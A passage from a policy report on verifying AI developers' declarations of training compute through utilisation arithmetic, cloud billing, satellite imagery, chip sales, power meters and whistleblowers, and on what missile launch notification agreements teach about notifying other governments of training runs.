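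The most likely innocent explanation is that the cluster was also doing other work. At 35 per cent utilisation, the declared run would take only about 18 per cent of the cluster's time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest paid for things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Serving customers takes additional compute, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

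So 18 per cent would not be strange for a cluster on which Alder does all its research. But Denain and Wu's shares cover about a year of spending, and a large run presumably takes a bigger share while it is under way. If Alder had described the cluster as reserved for this run, other work could not account for the rest.

Downtime is a weaker excuse. During the training of Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent. For downtime to explain Alder's figure, the cluster would have had to be idle for more than 70 of the 90 days. Late delivery of chips could explain a little more. If half of them arrived halfway through the period, the cluster's capacity would fall by a quarter, to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would widen the gap between the cluster's capacity and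 Alder's figure, because chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

The gap is too large for ordinary measurement error to explain, but smaller than the tenfold difference that Erben and colleagues would count as evidence of non-compliance. Their test compares two estimates of the same run, so a recipient should not apply it to a company's entire stock of chips. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 advanced chips, about 24 times as many as it declared for V3. DeepSeek shared those chips with the investment fund High-Flyer, and they were also used for trading, research and work for customers.

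### Accounting for the rest of the cluster

If Alder says that other jobs used most of the cluster, the recipient can ask it to account for the chips' time. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation needs about 79 million chip-hours. If Alder shows that the other 137 million went to other work, no single run on that cluster can have passed the threshold, including the declared one. A cautious recipient would assume 60 per cent utilisation. The run would then need only 46 million chip-hours, so Alder would have to account for 170 million.

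*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes compute accounting as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above a threshold. The paper proposes that hardware produce the necessary records automatically, without revealing what each job was. Until that technology is ready, data centre operators could keep a register of jobs, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests. A data centre that both sides trust could then rerun part of a registered job to confirm that the job took place as described.

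The account has to cover all of Alder's large clusters, including rented ones, because a company can train one model at several sites. It also has to continue from one quarter to the next, or a long run could look like two short ones.

Comparing figures catches careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but a developer that has worked out a complete and consistent set of false numbers will pass. Erben and colleagues accept this weakness. To overcome it, the recipient needs evidence from someone other than the developer. For a declared run, the obvious source is the company that supplied the chips.

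### Cloud providers' records

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. To bill a customer, these providers have to know how many chips it rents, how the chips are connected and how long it keeps them. A customer that rents tens of thousands of closely linked chips for three months is probably training a large model.

Billing records give an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used for training, but they do not show how the customer divided that compute among its jobs. More detailed monitoring of the chips and the traffic between them could narrow the estimate, but customers might fear that it would expose their secrets. Billing records are also less independent when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, as at Google. A developer determined to mislead could also split its work among providers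 so that none had a complete record of it.

Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version that suits a disclosure scheme well. The developer asks its provider to confirm the relevant figures to the recipient, and the provider is free to refuse. Alder's provider might confirm only the number of chips, the dates and the total chip-hours. The developer's consent avoids most of the legal difficulty.

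Cloud providers could also help find developers that have declared nothing. Governments can require them to identify their largest customers, as banks must identify account holders to prevent money laundering. Biden's revoked order required a basic version of this for foreign customers who trained highly capable models on American clouds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a rule, the US government cannot know how China is using compute. A voluntary scheme cannot impose the rule, but it can ask cloud companies to join and report how many customers have rented enough compute for a covered run.

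### Where an undeclared run would leave traces

How much physical evidence a training run leaves depends heavily on its size. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to finish each run in 90 days, at the same speed and 35 per cent utilisation as before. The power figures assume 10 megawatts (MW) for every 10,000 chips, the ratio *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses for Nvidia's H100 chip.

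| Run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Would a dedicated site stand out in satellite images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 110,000 | 110 MW | Yes |
| A run at 10^26 | 37,000 | 37 MW | Yes |
| Birch, 3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 11 MW | Probably |
| A run at 10^25 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW | Probably not |
| Cedar, 2 × 10^23 | 73 | Less than 0.1 MW | No |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Larger sites are easier to detect mainly because of their cooling. A building with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, it can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that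 size in its sample and missed all those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

This is another argument for setting the threshold of a core category at 10^26 rather than 10^25. A run just above 10^26 needs a site that outsiders can usually find, unless the developer accepts a much longer run, which would take about eleven months with 10,000 chips.

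Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. As of 3 December 2026, it estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. But Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a site, or how much of the site that company uses.

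Epoch AI's entry for a Chinese site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. By the calculation above, that would be enough for a run of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The images cannot show whether such a run has taken place.

If a secretariat is going to challenge a company using satellite images, it also matters whether the method behind the estimate is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that SemiAnalysis sells its data centre tracker to companies and does not publish it. Epoch AI publishes its method, so a company that disagrees with an estimate can point to the step it thinks is wrong.

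### Chip sales

Few factories make AI chips, so sales records can reveal capacity that satellites miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would have governments collect several years of records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies have declared. Foreign inspectors would check only samples. If a company had bought 60,000 chips but declared clusters containing 40,000, the comparison would show that 20,000 were unaccounted for.

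Public information already helps with this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as the chips in the table, they could carry out 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Nobody has suggested that one group controls them all, but a gap that large makes it hard to say that no run went undeclared.

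Today's figures are also less precise than a register would be. Epoch AI infers who bought Nvidia's chips from the company's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so sales records identify the cloud provider but not the developer using the chips.

### Power meters

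A power meter at a known site can show more about what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data from a meter for a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide its training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Some disguises worked for short periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective one.

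Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current supplied to a chip on real hardware for about 23 hours. A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate an inspector would have about 245 to explain over a 90-day run. A more serious weakness is that if the operator is already training a model while the program learns what is normal, the program may miss hidden training later without any sign that something is wrong.

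Both methods distinguish training from other work, but they don't show whether a run is large enough to fall within a scope clause. Members of a disclosure scheme may train any number of small models without reporting them. A meter would therefore help most at sites where the operator claims to do no training. At other sites, it could show on which days a large cluster was training, and the recipient could compare those days with the dates in the notices. Installing a sensor inside a data centre also requires the operator's consent, which is a much bigger commitment than volunteering to fill in a form.

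### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification that could work largely independently of one another. Three use hardware with many problems that developers must still solve before states could rely on it. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence, and are available now. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up and treat satellite images as a weaker supplement.

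An employee can reveal which run a company left out and whether it did so on purpose, which images and sales records can't show. But this only works if someone who knows about the run is willing to report it, and for that reason Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective programmes that rely on such reports are. A run by a small, loyal team may never come to light. If no employee reports a missing run, that is therefore only weak evidence that the company has declared everything.

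A voluntary scheme may also leave whistleblowers without legal protection. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may not be breaching any law. The scheme's text should therefore make each member promise not to punish staff, including contractors, who tell the secretariat about an undeclared run. Staff should also get a summary of the scope clause, since an engineer cannot report an omission without knowing what the company was supposed to declare.

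| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | How the customer divided them among jobs |
| Chip sales | Capacity that nobody has declared | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Satellite images and permits | The location and rough size of large sites | Small sites; who is using a site |
| Power meters | When a cluster is training | Which model it is training, and whether other sites are involved |
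| Whistleblowers | Deliberate omissions | That nothing was omitted |

### Which scope clauses outsiders can check

The same evidence helps with some scope clauses much more than with others, and a drafter should consider this before settling on one.

| Scope test | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Named companies | The list |
| Company revenue | Published accounts |
| Spending on AI research | Accounts that report it separately, or estimates from power use and cloud bills |
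| Training compute | Chip numbers and dates, or parameters and tokens |
| Biological training data | A description of the data, and somebody able to inspect it |
| Dangerous ability | Access to the finished model, and tests that both sides accept |
| "Most advanced" | Access to this model and to its rivals' best models, some of them unreleased |

Outsiders can check a company's approximate size without an audited count of its chips. OpenAI publishes no such count, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates its capacity in two ways. The estimate based on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the one based on its reported cloud spending is 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its power capacity was about three-quarters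 of OpenAI's, according to a leaked OpenAI memo. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and the memo, which comes from a rival, is not a neutral source. Both companies are clearly large on either measure.

These estimates are good enough for a developer-based test but far too coarse to reveal an undeclared run. The range around the higher OpenAI figure extends about 450,000 chips above it and 490,000 below. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 37,000 chips, less than a tenth of the margin on either side.

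Before a model is released, anyone checking a claim about its dangerous abilities needs the developer to give them access. A clause covering only the "most advanced" models is even harder to check. If Alder says its new model falls short of the frontier, a rival can disprove this only by revealing what its own unreleased model can do.

A clause based on biological data would work mainly with companies willing to comply, because a run like Cedar's needs fewer than a hundred chips and would leave almost no trace that outsiders could detect.

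### What weak checking does to membership

If nobody checks the reports, honest members of the scheme are at a disadvantage. Suppose Alder accurately reports a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rival with a run of the same size reports 9 × 10^25. Alder now has to file the fuller disclosures that apply above 10^26, and anyone who sees both figures will think the rival gets similar results with less than a third of the compute. Alder cannot prove that the rival's figure is false. Its managers may decide to leave the scheme, or to count compute in a way that gives a lower figure next time.

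Baker and colleagues describe the same problem between states. A government may refuse to restrain its own developers if it can't tell whether a rival is doing the same. They cite signs that lawmakers in the United States and China have already retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. A disclosure scheme is much less demanding than restraint, so the fear should be weaker.

Readers also discount reports they cannot check. Suppose customers would give a company $5 million in extra business for a report they fully believed. An accurate report costs the company $3 million, counting staff time and lost secrecy, and a careless one costs almost nothing. If customers think half the reports are careless but can't tell which, any report brings in about $2.5 million. The honest company loses $500,000 by filing, while the careless company makes a profit. If honest companies then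 stop filing, customers have reason to trust the remaining reports even less. An outside check that customers believed would restore the full $5 million, so an honest company could pay up to $2 million for one without losing money.

Real companies vary widely in what they let outsiders check. According to Stanford (2025), IBM was the only one of thirteen developers in its transparency index to give researchers enough detail to replicate its training data and to give outsiders such as auditors access to that data. Stanford attributes the differences mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. That fits the example, in which an honest company gains little unless somebody can confirm its honesty.

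Stricter checking can also drive members away. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of those who run it, and Erben and colleagues expect cloud providers to resist demands that compromise their customers' confidentiality. A voluntary scheme should probably begin with checks that use figures companies already have. If those figures are inconsistent, it could ask a cloud provider for confirmation, and bring in an auditor only if that fails to settle the matter. Most members would then never be audited, though the possibility would remain for all of them.

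### The value of an unchecked record

Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that a notice nobody can verify today still commits the company to a dated, signed statement, and that evidence to check it against may turn up later. Denain and Wu could estimate how two Chinese developers had used their compute only because both companies went public in January 2026 and disclosed their research spending to investors. Court cases, leaks and former employees can also bring out such evidence. A manager tempted to understate a run has to consider what might come out over the next several years, as well as what the recipient can check this month.

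Auditors due to start work under the Joint Commitment could also use the record, comparing a company's notices with its internal logs if their terms allowed it. Without a notice, they would have no claim to check against the logs.

The law may also give a voluntary statement some force. American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers about things that matter to their decisions. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can break the law if it tells consumers that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaches a firm, verifiable commitment in that code in a way likely to affect their decisions. This favours precise wording. A court could apply a commitment such as "We report every run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts", but "we aim to be transparent about our most advanced systems" is probably too vague.

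Consumer law helps less with confidential notices, because a document cannot mislead customers who never see it. Other rules may apply instead, such as in the United States, where knowingly giving a federal agency false information about a material matter can be a crime. A drafter who wants both kinds of protection could have each member publish a short statement that its confidential notices are complete and accurate.

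The record is much less useful if the evidence behind it has disappeared. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues advise against asking for logs from every chip and suggest averages for the number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. The scheme could collect those averages with each notice and ask developers to keep the underlying logs and cloud bills for five years.

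## Lessons from notification of missile launches

Long-range missile launches, like frontier training runs, are risky, expensive and partly secret, and governments have given one another advance notice of them for decades. When a state tests such a missile, other states' early-warning officers may have only minutes to decide whether it is an attack. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American missiles fired from a submarine. With advance notice, officers know to expect a test.

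The broadest of the arrangements for notifying missile launches is a voluntary code without inspectors, much like the schemes proposed for training runs. Its drafters also had to decide which launches to cover and how much detail to ask for, and some powerful states have not joined. Several pairs of states have made narrower agreements, so we can compare a broad scope with a narrow one.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

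In 2002, 93 states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCoC). It now has 145 members. Membership is free and open to every state, and members may keep and test missiles.

According to nonproliferation.eu's *Key documents about the HCoC*, members of the Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) send a declaration every year and a notice before each launch. The declaration outlines a state's policies on ballistic missiles and space launchers, and gives the number and general class of those it launched in the previous year. The notice gives the general class of the missile or launcher, the launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. Members send both through a restricted website that Austria manages. They can also invite foreign observers to their launch sites, as Norway, Japan and France have done.

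The Code covers space launchers because a state could use a civilian space programme to conceal work on missiles. Voluntary disclosure can likewise cover every training run above a threshold, whatever the developer says the model is for.

The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft instead of following a high arc. Three states had cruise missiles in 2002. By 2022, at least 25 did, while the number with ballistic missiles had fallen from 34 to at least 27, according to *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. At the 2022 meeting, several members proposed adding cruise missiles, but all decisions require consensus and the members did not agree.

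The main countries outside the Code are China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria. All seven have ballistic missiles, while well over 100 of the Code's 145 members have none. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how well the Code covers missile tests, just as the number of Hiroshima reports is a poor measure of how well they cover frontier training runs.

### How many members file

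The share of members that file annual declarations is not public, so outsiders depend on people close to the Code. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022), a brief from an EU-funded project that supports the Code, reports that about a third of members filed in 2005 and more than two-thirds a few years later. The increase came mainly from states without missiles. Maitre and Meyzonnade attribute it partly to the Nil Form, a simplified declaration that members introduced in 2004. They call the filing rate among states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory" but give no figure.

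*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, is more critical and calls compliance patchy. Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not complying. The United States began sending notices in June 2010, more than seven years after the Code took effect. Each government could see without an inspector that it had received no notices from the other. Outsiders now cannot tell whether either state files every notice it should.

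The Nil Form is an encouraging precedent for the yearly statement proposed earlier, which would cover developers like Cedar, the small biology company with no run above a general threshold. Such a form can raise the filing rate with almost no extra work. But a secretariat should publish a separate rate for members that carried out covered runs. Otherwise, a hundred empty forms could make the overall rate look high even if the largest developers had failed to file two notices.

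### China's notice in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. New Zealand said China informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). An American official complained that the United States had received only a few hours' notice and too little detail (The Straits Times, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*). China replied that the test was routine and that it had notified the relevant countries in advance (Khaliq and Gokce, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*, 2026).

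Both sides could be right, because China had never promised these countries a specific amount of notice. Even the Code would not have settled the dispute, because it sets no deadline for notice and does not firmly define the launches it covers.

On 11 August, the United States and 40 other countries made a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. They called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space launchers, with the four details the Code lists. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political". He said China had given some notices voluntarily, and that neither this practice nor the Code obliged it to give more.

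All the countries behind the statement belong to the Code, yet they were asking China to accept a deadline that the Code does not contain. They could have criticised two hours' notice more easily if the Code's drafters had included a 24-hour deadline in 2002.

China has other objections to the Code besides the deadline. Chinese officials say that established missile powers wrote it without enough regard for developing countries, and they would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations. Alberque and colleagues add that China may fear notices would help American intelligence services prepare to watch its tests. China has also argued that openness does more harm to a state with a smaller arsenal, because such a state relies on concealment to protect its missiles. A developer behind the frontier could make a similar argument about its training methods.

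### Agreements between two states

China did accept a minimum of 24 hours' notice in a 2009 agreement with Russia. The table compares that agreement with two others, using the terms and records that Alberque and colleagues describe.

| | US and Soviet Union, 1988 | India and Pakistan, 2005 | Russia and China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, except those fired from a submerged submarine | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions; space launchers |
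| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 72 hours before the launch window | 24 hours |
| How long a notice stays valid | 4 days | 5-day launch window | 14 days |
| Permitted omissions | None | None stated | Two launches a year, after a stricter first five years |
| Known record | No reported disruption | Each side complains of missing notices | Extended in 2020 until December 2030 |

The 1988 launch notification agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union has only six short articles. Russia, which inherited the agreement, reportedly notified the United States in 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The agreement has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Compliance records are mostly confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer from the absence of accusations that both sides still comply.

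In 2000, the United States and Russia tried to go much further. They planned a joint centre in Moscow, staffed day and night by both countries, to share live early-warning data. A second agreement would have extended notices to shorter-range missiles and required a report after each launch. Neither came into operation. The two governments fell out over missile defence and also disagreed about funding, liability and tax.

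Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last when they address a real security concern, and that two-state agreements have generally worked better than multilateral ones. The evidence for this is reasonable but thin. States made these agreements with the rivals whose missiles worried them most, so the agreements may have lasted as much because of strong motives as because of their modest, clear terms. India and Pakistan also agreed to exact terms, but their record is poor.

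A notification agreement with a narrow scope can also leave out events that cause a crisis. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries' 2005 agreement on advance notice of missile tests does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. An agreement on training runs would likewise need a separate duty to report accidents, and that duty should also apply to models below the compute threshold.

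### Proposals for AI

In May 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told members of the Hague Code that a UN advisory board was looking at similar measures for emerging technologies. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, which make a rival's behaviour more predictable without requiring it to disarm. Nakamitsu did not name any measures that the board had chosen (*Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*, 2026).

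OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on measures of this kind for AI in 2023. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the results:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and their risks
- watermarks and other ways to trace the origin of content
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
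- sharing datasets and evaluations

None of these is advance notice of a training run. Shoker and colleagues observe that companies are often willing to publish safety research because it doesn't reveal how to improve a model's performance, and that states resist revealing their capabilities. Notice of a run reveals something about capability, which may be why it is not on the list.

Shoker and colleagues' general case for confidence-building measures still fits notices well. A measure can begin with few parties, which makes it easier to negotiate, and states that distrust each other can start with something small and turn it into formal rules later. Shoker and colleagues expect many measures to need private companies' participation, because those companies develop most of the models.

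The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also begins with a small group, but would do far more than require notice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Alder, the large closed laboratory, and Birch, the efficient open-weight developer, could not carry out their planned runs, and Cedar would need approval. The treaty's governing council would start with only those two countries, partly because fewer parties can change the rules more quickly. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and sets out stages leading up to it.

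Mutual notice would be a sensible early stage because it does not require either government to stop a company from doing anything. But the treaty's thresholds would be a poor choice for it. The treaty aims to prevent dangerous models, and its thresholds are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Two governments that mainly want to follow each other's largest projects could begin at 10^26 FLOP instead. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 23 new models above that level worldwide in 2027, so they would exchange perhaps two notices a month.

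Relations between the United States and China could make even this difficult. China cut off all defence contacts with the United States in August 2022, and has often cancelled meetings during disputes. In 2014, the two countries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, but it is non-binding and does not specify any activity that either side must notify. An agreement on training runs should therefore provide for automatic notices through a permanent office, even when meetings are cancelled. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such offices in 1987, a year before their launch agreement.

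### Where the comparison fails

A missile launch notification code can work without inspectors, at least between states with the right satellites and radar, because those states can see launches for themselves. If China launches without notice, the United States knows within minutes that a notice is missing, and if the notice arrives late, it can work out exactly how late. A training run produces no such signal, so missing or late notices could not be detected in the same way.

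In this respect, a training run is more like work in a closed laboratory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed the programme. The treaty relies on states to report on themselves and has no formal inspections. The parallel is imperfect because the treaty bans the weapons, while a notice scheme allows the runs, so a government has less reason to hide them. It may still hide a run to protect a military project or a company's lead, and the other government might never find out.

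Notices of training runs also serve a different purpose from launch notices. A launch notice prevents a mistake that officers might otherwise make within minutes, so 24 hours' notice is enough, and the notice is worthless a week later. Nobody has to decide within minutes how to respond to a training run, and notices of these runs are useful over months as a record of how many large runs a rival carries out and how fast the runs are growing. Governments may therefore feel less urgency about signing an agreement, and a late notice does less harm.

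Governments control their own missiles, but companies carry out most large training runs. Space launches offer a partial precedent, because the agreement between Russia and China covers launches that third parties carry out from either country's territory, as well as the two states' own launches from abroad. A similar agreement on AI would have each government report training runs on its territory and runs that its companies carry out elsewhere. It would also cover runs by a government's own laboratories, which a scheme for companies might miss.

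However, a government may not know about every training run if no law requires companies to report them, so it should not promise to notify the other government of every run. It could instead promise to pass on every notice it receives and attach a list of the companies that have agreed to file. The other government would then know which developers the notices cover and could ask about any missing from the list.

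### Terms that carry over

Much of the wording in the missile agreements can still be adapted. The table suggests how two governments might do this.

| Term | Missile agreements | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Range above 2,000 km (Russia and China) | Planned training compute above 10^26 FLOP |
| Description | General class of missile | A band of compute, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
| Place | Launch area, and often the impact area | Country only |
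| Deadline | At least 24 or 72 hours | At least 24 hours before the start |
| Changes of date | No new notice within 4 to 14 days | No new notice if the run starts within 14 days of the planned date |
| Confirmation | Within 48 hours of launch (Russia and China) | Within two weeks of the end of training |

Reporting a band lets the other government know roughly how large a project is without revealing the exact figure that a competitor would want. Alder's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would fall in the same band as one of 8 × 10^26. The home government could still receive the precise figure.

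A disclosure can leave out the training run's location because ships and aircraft don't have to avoid a data centre, and giving the location along with the dates would help attackers.

The short deadline works only between governments, because a rival government mainly needs to know that the run exists. A home government that plans to test the model needs more time. Developers usually commit their chips at least a few days before training, so the home government would have time to forward the notice.

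Russia and China notify each other of missiles fired roughly towards the other country. A criterion based on direction does not apply to AI training runs, because a model trained anywhere can cause harm anywhere. It is becoming outdated even for missiles. In 2021, China tested a system that could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction.

The permitted omissions would be more damaging for AI than for missile launches, because a country could use them to leave out its two largest training runs of the year. Yet China accepted an agreement with such an exception, and a government with military projects may insist on one. An AI agreement could instead let each country delay two notices a year until after training has ended. This would protect a sensitive project while it is under way and still produce a complete record.

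Either government can block a change to the scope, as any member of the Hague Code can, so the two also need a way to keep it up to date. The agreement between Russia and China had a ten-year term and required them to discuss an extension a year before it ended. Ten years is far too long for a compute threshold. A two-year term would make both governments review the threshold while it still picks out the largest runs, although it would also give each a regular chance to leave.
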